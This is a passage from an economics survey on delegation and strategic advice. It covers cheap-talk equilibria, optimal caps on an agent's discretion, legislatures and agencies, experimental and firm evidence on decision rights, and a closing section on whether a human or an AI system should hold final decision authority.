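She can rely on a vaguer statement. If he says only whether the right budget is below or above 0.3, she chooses the middle of the range he names, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right budget is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so he does not care which he gets. He prefers 0.15 when the right budget is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he never gains by lying.

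Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium, the adviser divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the true state lies in. Economists call such advice cheap talk because it costs nothing to give and commits nobody. The theorem stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a new one.

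In the standard example, an agent at the border between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints. If a_i is the i-th border, this requires

(21) a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4k

Each interval is therefore 4k longer than the one below it. Alonso and Matouschek explain that an agent who always wants more is less credible the larger the project he recommends. There is room for N intervals only if 2kN(N − 1) is less than 1. At a bias of 0.05 the agent can send three distinguishable messages, at 0.1 he can send two, and from 0.25 upwards he can tell the principal nothing useful. With N as the largest possible number of messages, her average loss is

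(22) 1/(12N²) + k²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what she would lose if all the intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. At k = 0.1 the terms are 0.021 and 0.010, so her total loss is 0.031.

The agent loses from this vagueness too. *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky 2024) shows that with squared losses, the agent's expected loss from giving advice is always the principal's loss plus k². At k = 0.1 he loses 0.041, compared with 0.010 if he could bind himself to tell the truth. He can't, because in each case he would rather exaggerate. Formula (22) also gives the best case for advice, since there is always another equilibrium in which the principal ignores him and he has no reason to say anything informative.

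An adviser can be more precise if he cannot exaggerate by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example in which the right budget can take only four values, 0.25 apart. At a bias of 0.1, an adviser who knows that the right budget is 0.25 wants 0.35. The truth gets him 0.25, and the smallest possible exaggeration gets him 0.5. He tells the truth because 0.25 is closer to what he wants. Once the bias exceeds 0.125, he lies. A manager may therefore be more trustworthy about how many machines he needs than about how much money he needs.

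Advice can also work better when the decision has several parts. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell one of two goods and does not care which, so he can truthfully tell the buyer which is better. If both goods and the buyer's alternative are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, his advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a manager who always exaggerates his total budget might still be honest about which of two projects deserves the money. Wolitzky warns that some results of this type may be fragile, because even a slight preference between the options could decide what an adviser says.

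A principal might also ask a second adviser and compare the answers. This can make both advisers honest if they like the same decision least and she could justify taking it whenever their reports conflict. Wolitzky presents this as an illustration and says the assumption is not necessarily realistic.

### Why giving the decision away can be better

If the agent decides, he chooses θ + k, and the principal always loses k². At k = 0.1 that is 0.010, about a third of her loss with advice. Delegation makes the budget too large by 0.1, whereas with advice she can be wrong by as much as 0.35 in either direction, because the upper interval runs from 0.3 to 1.

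In the standard example, delegation is better than taking advice whenever advice would be useful at all. If the agent can send two or more messages, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term of (22) alone is at least k². If he can send only one, delegation is still better than ignoring him as long as the bias is below about 0.29.

In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein compared delegating a decision with keeping it and taking advice. According to Alonso and Matouschek, he showed that for many distributions of the state, a principal does better to delegate completely than to keep the decision when she cannot commit to how she will use the advice. Dessein also found that she typically gains nothing by keeping a veto, and usually loses, unless her interests and the agent's conflict severely.

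The argument depends on the decision being a matter of degree. If the principal can only approve or reject an acquisition, and would follow the chief executive's recommendation, the chief executive can get either outcome by recommending it. Taking his advice then has the same result as delegating to him, as with rubber-stamping in the initiative model.

### Setting a limit

A principal who delegates completely accepts budgets above 1 million, although she knows the right budget is never that large. She can do better by setting a cap. For any bias k below one half, the best cap is 1 − k, which is the average right budget in the cases where the agent takes the maximum. In the earlier example, the bias was 300,000, so the best cap was 700,000.

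The principal loses k² when the agent chooses freely, which happens with probability 1 − 2k, and less on average when he takes the maximum. Her average loss is

(23) k²(1 − 2k) + 2k³/3 = k² − 4k³/3

| Bias k | Messages the agent can send | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
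| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than ignoring the agent, but delegation with a cap is better than either. The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, reducing the loss from delegation by 13 per cent at a bias of 0.1, compared with 40 per cent at 0.3. At 0.5, the best cap is so low that the agent always chooses the maximum allowed, so the principal does just as well deciding alone.

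Bengt Holmström posed the general problem in 1977 and again in 1984. The principal picks a set of permitted actions, and the agent chooses his favourite from it. Alonso and Matouschek credit Holmström with proving that a best set exists, and Melumad and Shibano (1991) with solving for it when the state is uniformly distributed and preferences take a particular form.

### Why she must not use what she learns

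A request below the cap reveals the right budget, so the principal is tempted to grant less than the agent asks for. If he expects this, he will ask for more. At a bias of 0.1, they then return to cheap talk, with a loss of 0.031. She keeps her loss at 0.0087 only if she cannot change a permitted choice, or if she cares enough about her reputation not to.

Holmström noted that letting an agent choose from a set of options is equivalent to asking him for information and promising to respond to it in a fixed way. Advice therefore differs from delegation mainly in whether the principal has committed to a response. For example, a chief executive could let a division head set his own budget up to a limit, or she could promise to approve any budget he proposes up to that limit. The outcome is the same as long as she keeps her promise.

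She may also be able to commit only partly. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.1 and she can resist changing a decision only if the change she wants is 0.05 or less. She can then offer the agent a list of three budgets, of about 0.12, 0.35 and 0.78. Each is 0.05 larger than the budget she would choose once she knew why he had picked it, and her average loss is 0.018. Alonso and Matouschek show that whenever the principal can resist only temptations smaller than the agent's bias, she can do no better than offer a list of separate options. They give the example of a dean who lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three juniors, even if the junior candidates turn out to be better than expected.

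### When a simple limit is the best rule

A cap lets the agent choose from an interval with no gaps. This is not always best, because the principal could also forbid some actions in the middle. For a constant bias and squared losses, and a principal who can fully commit, Alonso and Matouschek show that a cap is the best possible rule if

(24) F(θ) + k f(θ) rises throughout the range of θ

where F(θ) is the probability that the state is no higher than θ and f(θ) is its density. The condition fails only where the density falls steeply, by a proportion of more than 1/k per unit. The uniform distribution always satisfies it. So does any smooth distribution if the bias is small enough.

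If the expression in (24) falls throughout the range, the principal should ignore the agent. Suppose small budgets are much more likely to be right than large ones, with a density proportional to exp(−θ/0.2). At a bias of 0.1, the best cap is about 0.85, according to a new calculation. At a bias of 0.3, she should set the budget at 0.19 without asking him. If she set any higher cap, the right budget would average less than the cap in the cases where he took the maximum, so she would want to lower the cap further. Alonso and Matouschek suggest that rigid rules in large firms, which seem to waste what employees know, may be a reasonable response to this problem.

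The principal may also need to leave a gap between the permitted actions if the agent's bias changes with the state. For example, a cautious manager may adjust too little to circumstances, so that his preferred budget rises evenly from 0.4 when the right budget is 0 to 0.6 when it is 1. If he can choose freely, the principal loses 0.053 on average. If she allows only 0.25 and 0.75, he chooses the smaller budget when the right one is below 0.5 and the larger one otherwise, and her average loss falls to 0.021. If she also allowed 0.5, he would choose it in every state, and the budget would no longer respond to circumstances. Melumad and Shibano found that the best rule permits just two actions if the bias is sensitive enough to the state.

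In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find the best set for more general preferences and show that it is an interval when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. One of their applications is a regulator who sets the rules for a monopolist with private information. In practice, such rules often cap the price a company may charge.

### When the agent still has to learn

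If the agent has to work to learn the state, the principal may want to forbid the action that both of them would choose without information. Dezső Szalay studied this case in 2005, with an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants but alone bears the effort of research. An uninformed agent who may choose freely can settle for that action, a middle option. If the principal forbids it, staying uninformed leaves the agent worse off than before, so he has more reason to learn the state.

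A new example shows that limiting the agent's choices can reduce the principal's loss by increasing his effort. The state is again uniform, the bias is zero, and an agent who exerts effort e learns the state with probability e at a cost of 0.0625e². If he can choose any budget, he exerts effort of 0.67 and picks 0.5 when he does not learn the state. The principal's average loss is 0.028. If she forbids budgets between 0.35 and 0.65, he raises his effort to 0.83 and her average loss falls to 0.020, even though he sometimes learns that the right budget is one she has forbidden.

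If the agent's research cost is twice as high, the same gap raises the principal's loss from 0.056 to 0.063. His effort rises only from 0.33 to 0.41, so he still usually learns nothing, and the forbidden middle would then have been the best choice. The rule also requires a different kind of commitment. When the agent learns nothing, both of them would prefer to lift the ban, and if he expects it to be lifted, it has no effect on his effort.

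Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, add a bias towards higher actions. They assume that the principal would choose a simple cap if the agent already knew the state. When he first has to learn it, they find that the best set takes one of three forms:

- a cap together with a gap around the action he would choose without information, which is best if his bias is small enough;
- an interval with a cap and no gap, which is best if his bias is large enough and his effort responds to incentives in a suitable way;
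- an interval plus one very high action, which can be best if information is very expensive.

Both parties consider the very high action in the last of these sets too high in every state. The agent uses it only when he learns that the state is extremely high and every action in the interval is too low for him. The prospect of using it gives him another reason to investigate.

Ball and Gao also find that, for a range of cost functions, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. Suppose she wants to increase the agent's loss from staying uninformed. An uninformed agent with no bias wants 0.5, as she does, so forcing him 0.1 away from it adds 0.01 to both their losses. An uninformed agent with a bias of 0.05 wants 0.55. If she forbids everything between 0.45 and 0.65, he can do no better than 0.45, which adds 0.01 to his loss but only 0.0025 to hers. If she did not need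 to motivate research, she would want his bias to be as small as possible.

What an expert learns about may depend on who makes the decision. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) models an expert who chooses how much to find out about his own interests and about the decision-maker's. He studies only what matters to him if he will decide himself, but he also studies what matters to her if he has to persuade her, because this reduces the conflict that would make his advice vague. Dessein's argument for delegation is therefore weaker when the expert has not yet done his research. Argenziano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how much an expert investigates.

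### When the principal does not know what to expect

The rules so far require the principal to know how likely each state is. The headquarters of a firm entering a new market may have no basis for such an estimate, although the local manager will see the conditions on arrival. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the highest expected loss in any state. It again assumes squared losses, a constant bias k and states between 0 and 1.

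If the principal has to fix one set of permitted actions, an elaborate rule won't reduce her worst-case loss. When the agent's bias, k, is at most one half, she might as well let him choose anything from 0 to 1, which has a worst-case loss of k². When his bias is larger, she should set the action at 0.5 herself. Capping his choice below 1 may reduce her average loss, but in some states she would still bear his full bias.

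She can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. He and colleagues illustrate this with a bias of 0.5, for which the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose that she imposes an action of 0.25 with probability one third, and lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability two thirds. The fixed action is bad in high states and the free choice is bad in low ones, so combining them lowers the worst-case loss to 0.1875.

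The best rule of all has three parts. A default action is always available, the actions just above it are never available, and above this gap the agent may be allowed to choose from an interval whose lower and upper ends are drawn at random. The default is

(25) a₀ = k[1 − ½ exp(1 − 1/k)]

and the gap extends from a₀ to at least 2k − a₀. At a bias of 0.5, the default is 0.41, nothing between 0.41 and 0.59 is ever allowed, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.166. He and colleagues prove that no other rule that gives the agent a reason to be honest, with or without lotteries, can guarantee less.

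Randomness helps because it discourages exaggeration. Let μ(θ) be the average action in state θ and τ(θ) its variance. To keep an agent honest, the rule must satisfy

(26) τ′(θ) = 2[θ + k − μ(θ)] μ′(θ)

If a higher report leads to a higher average action, an agent in a lower state is tempted to overstate the need. Since he dislikes uncertainty about the outcome, the principal can deter him by making the action less predictable after higher reports. This unpredictability makes her worse off too, so in the best rule the average action stops rising at θ = 1 − k. Nobody needs to be deterred from reporting the lowest state, so the action there is certain, which is why every version of the rule contains the same default, a₀. An agent in the lowest state wants k, which is more than a₀, and the gap above the default stops him from choosing a slightly higher action.

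The rule can also be an approval procedure. Headquarters announces a minimum size for a major expansion, and the manager then either keeps to the routine investment or applies for more. If he applies, a lottery with a known probability decides whether he may choose from the larger range or must return to the routine level. Researchers have suggested that this could help explain why companies' capital spending tends to be very low or quite high. Economists usually explain the pattern by the costs of adjusting capital, and the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

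The gain is large only when interests conflict strongly. By formula (25), the worst-case loss is a third lower than under the best fixed rule at a bias of 0.5, about 9 per cent lower at 0.3, and practically the same at 0.1. A principal whose manager is only slightly biased can therefore do without the lottery. The lottery remains optimal even if she knows only an upper limit on his bias, as He and colleagues show.

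Their conclusion depends on the principal knowing nothing about the distribution of the state. Earlier work shows that if she knows the distribution and it meets a condition similar to (24), an interval is best even if she may use lotteries. They also cite two studies in which she knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution, and the best rule is again an interval or a random choice between intervals.

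### Legislatures and agencies

Legislatures write limits on agencies' discretion into law. An environmental agency, for example, may know more than legislators about what a new filter can achieve, but want stricter emission standards than they do. The legislators can set the standard themselves or let the agency choose it within a range.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran model this choice for the US Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). Congress can work out the details of a policy in its own committees, or leave them to the executive and decide how much discretion to allow. They predict that Congress will allow more discretion where it knows less about a policy's effects and where the executive's aims are closer to its own. In their study of major laws passed since the Second World War, Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency.

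The uniform example leads to the same predictions. If the state can be anywhere between 0 and W, the best cap is W − k, and the agency gets its preferred policy with probability 1 − 2k/W. When the bias k is 0.3, this probability is 40 per cent if W is 1 and 70 per cent if W is 2. A legislature that is twice as uncertain should therefore leave an equally biased agency free much more often. If W stays at 1 and the bias falls to 0.1, the probability rises to 80 per cent.

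In political science, the ally principle is the preference for delegating to those with similar aims. Ball and Gao's result is an exception, since a legislature that wants an agency to build up expertise may prefer a slightly biased one.

Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz found in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004) that surprisingly few results in such models depend on legislators' dislike of risk, but many depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy. Under that assumption, an agency that learns the state of the world can correct for it exactly, whichever policy it wants to achieve. Real expertise is often narrower. An agency may know precisely what a pollution filter does but very little about what an emissions tax would do, so its knowledge is worth less to legislators who would prefer the tax.

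Legislators also have to leave the agency's choice alone once it has revealed what the agency knows. Passing a new law to overrule the agency usually takes the agreement of both chambers and the president in the United States, so small corrections are hardly worth the effort. Procedural rules can have a similar effect inside a legislature. If members may not amend a specialist committee's bill, the committee has less reason to fear that they will use its expertise against it. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) apply the theory to the design of such legislative rules.

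## What experiments and company data show about delegation between people

An organisation chart shows who has the right to decide, but testing the models also requires finding out who controls the result. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefited from past decisions, or finding out whose favour others in the organisation try to win. For example, if managers mostly approve the projects that engineers enjoy working on, the engineers probably have a good deal of real authority. Aghion and Tirole also mention the number of people a superior supervises and the concentration of ownership. But these are causes of real authority in their model, so a researcher who used them as measures could not also test whether they have the predicted effect.

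Counts of overruled proposals can mislead about a subordinate's real authority, even if nobody censors their own ideas. In the worked example of the initiative model, if only two projects are worth considering, the boss overrules her subordinate in 3 per cent of cases at a congruence of 0.8 and in 14 per cent at 0.3. His real authority is higher where she overrules him less, at 43 per cent compared with 26 per cent. But a boss also never overrules a subordinate who has stopped looking for projects and who therefore has no real authority.

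In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows what each person has learned, and so can tell whether a boss who approved a proposal knew enough to judge it.

### The initiative model as a card game

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a game played on computers. Across all versions, 504 people took part, most of them students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the rest paid nothing. The principal could first give the agent the right to pick a card, and she could not take that right back. Each player then chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was the percentage chance of seeing what every card was worth. The player without that right could then recommend a card before the other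 picked one. In the main versions, people played ten rounds with changing partners.

Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite and either 20 or 35 from the other's. Measured as gains over the face-up card, these payoffs give a congruence (α) of 0.33 or 0.83. Given the game's effort costs, a principal who cared only about her expected earnings would always keep the right to decide if α was 0.33 and always delegate it if α was 0.83.

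| α | β | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings if she kept the right | Principal's average earnings if she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals delegated more than twice as often when the agent's preferred option suited them well, as the model predicts. Even then, they kept the right to decide more than half the time, although those who delegated earned 30 to 45 per cent more.

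Once the search was over, people behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Informed principals who had kept the right to decide always picked their own favourite. Uninformed ones followed the agent's recommendation in 94 per cent of cases. This was rubber-stamping in the strict sense, because the screen hid what the recommended card was worth.

Delegation raised the agent's effort by more than the model predicts. With α and β both at 0.83, effort should have risen from 35 to 45, but it rose from about 27 to 59. With β at 0.33, it should have risen from 35 to 55, but it rose from 17 to 65. In all but one session, agents chose their effort with and without delegation before they learned which applied, so the difference did not come from principals delegating to agents who worked harder anyway.

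Part of the increase came from some agents making little effort when they lacked the right to decide. Depending on the version, agents without that right chose zero effort 29 to 50 per cent of the time, even though raising effort from 0 to 5 cost only 0.06 points. Principals who kept the right also searched harder than predicted, and both tendencies reduced the agent's real authority. When α and β were both 0.33, average efforts imply that the agent's proposal decided the outcome in about 5 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent in theory.

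One experimental result counts against the argument that a boss can gain by knowing less. In theory, an agent who expects his principal to search 10 points less should search 6 points more. In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, agents searched only 1.6 points more. If employees respond this weakly, an overloaded boss gets little extra initiative in return for the control she loses. However, the researchers did not pay participants for accurate guesses about their partner's effort, and careless guesses would make the response look weaker than it was.

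### Why principals kept the right

Pessimism about their agents does not fully explain why principals kept the decision right. Fehr and colleagues asked principals what effort they expected and calculated what delegation would have earned them if those expectations were right. When both congruences were 0.83, 68 per cent of the decisions to keep the right cost the principal money by her own estimates. When β was 0.33, 92 per cent did. Lack of practice was not the main reason either, since in a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, the delegation rate rose at first but averaged only 56.5 per cent over the second half.

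Being overruled seems to have made principals less willing to delegate. When a principal has delegated and the agent picks his favourite card, she earns the same whether or not she had found her own favourite, so her search should not affect whether she delegates again. But principals who had found their favourite and seen the agent ignore it were about 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had found nothing. In a questionnaire after the 50-round version, principals also rated being overruled in this way lower than having found nothing, at 4.6 compared with 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

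Fehr and colleagues then ran a version in which the player without the right could neither search nor recommend, so nobody could overrule a principal who had delegated. Principals delegated 67 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in a similar version where agents could overrule them. Only 14 and 16 principals took part in these two versions, and the change also made the game simpler. Principals who could not be overruled still kept the right a third of the time, so a dislike of being overruled cannot fully explain why principals keep it.

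Fehr and colleagues prefer regret as the explanation. Principals searched less after delegating than when they kept the right to decide. A principal who delegated and still found her favourite therefore knew that she would also have found it if she had kept that right, and could have chosen it. In an online appendix, Fehr and colleagues distinguish this "overrule regret" from "loser regret", which a player feels after finding nothing when a harder search might have succeeded. Overrule regret could explain why some subordinates gave up searching, and loser regret could explain why those in charge searched too much.

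Loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, is a rival explanation. In a lecture on an earlier version of the work, Fehr (2010) called it a key force behind the reluctance to delegate. The evidence in the 2013 article includes six gambles, each with an even chance of winning 6 francs or losing between 2 and 7 francs. When delegating was profitable, people were 12 per cent less likely to delegate for each gamble they refused. But loss-averse people also refuse such gambles. Fehr and colleagues favour regret because loss aversion did little to explain how hard people searched. Their data are stronger evidence that being overruled matters than that regret is the reason.

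### The price of holding a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what people will give up to hold a decision right, beyond what the right earns them. Principals in the card game had to guess how hard the agent would work, and this experiment removed that guesswork. The principal and the agent each choose a project and an effort, which is the project's percentage chance of success. The principal also names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. She keeps the right if his effort is below that minimum, and otherwise it passes to him. Only the player who ends up with the right pays for effort.

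In one of the ten games, success brings the principal 220 points from her favourite project and 190 from the agent's, failure brings her 100, and an effort of E costs 0.01E². Her best effort is 60, which costs 36 and leaves her with an average of 136. If the agent decides instead, she has no effort cost, and an effort of 40 from him also gives her an average of 136. A principal who cares only about average earnings should accept any effort of 40 or more. If she insists on at least 60, she delegates only when it brings her an average of at least 154, so she gives up as much as 18 points, or 13 per cent, to stay in control.

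She might also insist on 60 because she dislikes risk. To allow for this, the second part of the experiment presents the same payoffs and probabilities as two lotteries, with no mention of delegation, and asks for the smallest sure sum she would take instead of each. These sums are called certainty equivalents, or CE. The value of the decision right is

(27) [CE(delegation lottery) − CE(control lottery)] / CE(control lottery)

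If she was indifferent between the two arrangements in the first part but values the delegation lottery more in the second, holding the right must have been worth the difference to her. The lotteries also pay another participant, as the projects did, so generosity or envy should affect both parts in the same way.

Bartling and colleagues found that people in Switzerland put a clearly positive value on the right to decide, and later experiments have confirmed this finding. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used the original instructions and software in an experiment with 210 participants. Their results for individuals did not differ significantly from the original results on any measure.

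Buffat and colleagues also tested teams of two principals, who discussed their choices by computer chat. On average, teams valued the right as much as individuals did, but teams that communicated well and agreed easily often placed no significant value on it. Teams with more conflict valued it about five times as much as the harmonious teams and twice as much as individuals. Buffat and colleagues conclude that a poor decision process distorts delegation. However, they sorted the teams afterwards, using the chats and a questionnaire, so the causation could also run the other way. Two people who both insist on control may be more likely to quarrel.

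### What people value about being in control

A person might want a decision right to have power over others, to be free of their interference, or to see her own choice carried out. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by repeating Bartling and colleagues' experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent:

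- a human, as in the original;
- a computer program that always chose the agent's favourite project and drew its effort at random, with no person affected;
- the same program, choosing on behalf of a human who did nothing but receive the payoff.

A principal paired only with the program has no power over another person and faces no interference from one, so any value she puts on the decision right must come from wanting to carry out her own choice, a motive Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. Adding the passive human gives her power over that person's payoff, and letting that person decide adds the possibility of interference. People in both countries valued the right, and of the three motives, only self-reliance had a significant effect.

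Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion in *Decision Rights*. In their experiment, a dislike of interference, rather than enjoyment of freedom or power, best explained people's behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference. Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants say what they would pay for control before they have made a choice, while in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, each principal has already chosen a project and an effort that the agent's choices may replace. Once people have made a choice, they may care mainly about seeing it carried out. Neither study finds that people enjoy power for its own sake, but both leave out the status and recognition that often come with power in real organisations.

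People also sometimes want to avoid deciding. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, offered people a menu of investments and let them choose one or leave the choice to someone else. People were more willing to give up control when they had to consider the options, and this was also true of experienced decision-makers. Bartling and colleagues' design cannot detect this motive, because the principal works out her own choice whether or not she delegates. An executive who delegates can avoid considering the options, so experiments like Bartling's may overstate how reluctant busy managers are to delegate.

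### Evidence from firms

Firm data cover decisions with much higher stakes than experiments do, but firms do not allocate decision rights at random. In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues studied French and British companies in the 1990s. They found, as expected, that decentralisation was more common where head office had less relevant experience to draw on: in younger firms, in firms close to the technological frontier and in more varied industries. This fits Aghion and Tirole's suggestion that headquarters should delegate innovations more readily than imitations.

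One of their main measures was whether a firm ran its units as profit centres, which is part of its formal structure. Aghion and Tirole point out that profit centres also make each manager's performance easier to measure, so the firm can pay him by results. In their model, this raises his real authority even if he gains no new rights, so a link with profit centres is hard to interpret as evidence about delegation. The findings are also correlations, and younger firms differ from older ones in many other ways.

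For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen interviewed plant managers in almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia about how much they could invest without asking headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. A spending limit is a formal rule, while the other answers partly describe real authority as the plant manager sees it. Firms with headquarters in regions where people trust one another more gave their plant managers more say. Within the same multinational, plant managers also had more say in countries that people in the home country trusted more, which rules out many differences between firms as explanations. The study also used religious similarity between two countries to predict trust, but this supports a causal reading only if religion has no other influence on how headquarters treats its plants.

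Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, found that decentralised firms coped better with the Great Recession in the industries hit hardest. Because the researchers measured decentralisation before the crisis, the firms' later performance cannot have caused it. Well-run firms may still have been both more decentralised and more resilient. The measure is again how much say headquarters gave plant managers, and the result concerns the value of local knowledge more than the effort people make to acquire it.

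José Liberti's *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* bears more directly on effort. He studied loan officers at a large bank before and after a reorganisation gave some of them more formal authority over credit decisions. Those who gained authority put more effort into their work and made more use of soft information about borrowers, as in the initiative model. A before-and-after comparison inside one bank is better evidence of cause than a survey of different firms, but the bank chose which officers gained authority rather than assigning it at random.

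Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) asked more than 1,000 chief executives and chief financial officers who made their firms' financial decisions. Chief executives were least willing to share or delegate decisions about mergers and acquisitions. They delegated more in large or complex firms and less when they knew a project particularly well. These findings agree with Aghion and Tirole's predictions, though executives may overstate their own part in important decisions.

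### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed bosses approve what the agent proposes, and informed ones choose for themselves | Card game | Supported |
| An agent who receives the right to decide works harder | Card game, Liberti's bank | Supported, with a larger effect than predicted in the card game |
| Principals delegate more when they know less | Acemoglu and colleagues, Graham and colleagues | Consistent correlations |
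| Principals delegate more to agents with similar aims | Card game | Supported |
| Principals delegate whenever they expect to earn more by it | Card game | Contradicted |
| People value a decision right only for what it earns them | Bartling, Ferreira and Buffat, each with colleagues | Contradicted |
| Agents work harder when they expect less scrutiny | Card game | Right direction, but much weaker than predicted |
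| A boss who can take a decision back finds it harder to delegate to an agent with very similar aims | None of these studies | Untested |

The last prediction comes from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model of promises. The card game's finding that similar aims led to more delegation does not count against it, because principals there gave away the right to decide permanently and met a new partner each round. The firm surveys do cover rights that headquarters could take back, and Bloom and colleagues' finding on trust suggests that such arrangements depend on whether people expect others to keep their word. But trusting a partner's word is different from sharing his aims, and the study did not measure how often plant managers and headquarters wanted the same thing.

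A laboratory test would need pairs who stay together, a principal who sees what each proposal is worth to her before she decides, and a way for her to adjust the agent's pay. Ending the relationship after each round with a probability of 20 per cent would have the same effect as a discount rate of 25 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier to illustrate Baker and colleagues' model, a promise to approve everything survives at discount rates up to 36 per cent if 60 per cent of the agent's projects are good for the principal, but only up to 13.5 per cent if 90 per cent are. The promise should therefore survive in the first case and break down in the second. Fehr and colleagues' results suggest that agents might respond only weakly to how often they expect the principal to overrule them. She would then lose less by breaking her promise than the model assumes, and informal delegation could fail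 in both cases.

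## Who should decide when an AI advises a human

In the initiative model, the principal had to spend her own time investigating before she could have good reason to overrule the agent. An AI system might do that work for her. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to this case and ask whether the AI or the human should have the final say.

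One example is a long-haul lorry that can drive itself. The driver may want to speed, or to go through a friend's town for lunch, but he may handle unusual roadworks better than the system does. Another is software that filters job applicants for a hiring manager, who may discriminate but can also see things that are not in a CV.

### An AI that investigates for the principal

With probability E, the AI learns what every project is worth, at no extra cost to the principal. Everyone knows E, and an informed AI always picks the principal's favourite project. The agent is a human worker who searches as in the initiative model, with effort e at cost g(e). He chooses e after the principal has given the final decision either to him or to the AI.

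If the AI decides, the principal expects

(28) u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB

and if the worker decides, she expects

(29) u_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB

These are (1) and (3) without her cost of investigating. The worker's payoffs are still (2) and (4), so his effort satisfies the same conditions as before, (6) and (8):

(30) (1 − E)b = g′(e_AI) if the AI decides

(31) (1 − βE)b = g′(e_H) if he decides

So he again works at least as hard when he has the final say as when the AI does. Whoever decides, he works less as the AI improves, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling asleep at the wheel.

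The principal gets at least EB either way, so the better arrangement is the one in which the worker adds more to that. The AI should decide if

(32) (1 − E)αe_AI ≥ (α − E)e_H

If E is greater than α, the right side is negative and the AI should always decide, because the worker's favourite project is then worth less to the principal than the AI's chance of finding her own favourite.

As a new example, let B = b = 1, E = 0.4 and β = 0.5, with an effort cost of e²/2. The worker's effort is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the AI decides and 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the worker decides. If the congruence α is 0.9, the principal expects 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72 when the AI decides and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 when the worker does.

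| α | Worker decides | AI decides | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The two arrangements are equally good when congruence is about 0.73. Above that, the worker's extra effort is worth more to the principal than the AI's better alignment with the principal's interests. Athey and colleagues also give a shorter condition for cost functions of this kind, but it inverts the ratio of the two efforts, and under it the AI would decide in both rows of the table. The calculations here use the general condition, (32), instead.

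### When no AI is better than a mediocre one

When congruence (α) is 0.9, the principal does best without an AI unless the AI is informed about 90 per cent of the time or more. Without one, the worker always finds his favourite project, which gives her a payoff of 0.90. Adding an AI raises her payoff only if E, the probability that the AI is informed, exceeds about 0.89 when the AI has the final say, or α when the worker keeps it. Her payoff under AI authority is lowest when E is 0.44, so giving the final say to an AI that is informed 40 per cent of the time is close to the worst case.

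This result depends on how well the worker would do alone. Suppose effort costs him twice as much, e² instead of e²/2. Without an AI, he finds a project only half the time, and the principal gets 0.45. With the same AI and the worker deciding, she gets 0.60. For quadratic costs, the general result of Athey and colleagues implies that a better AI always helps her if the worker would become informed no more than half the time, so the danger is greatest where people already do the job well.

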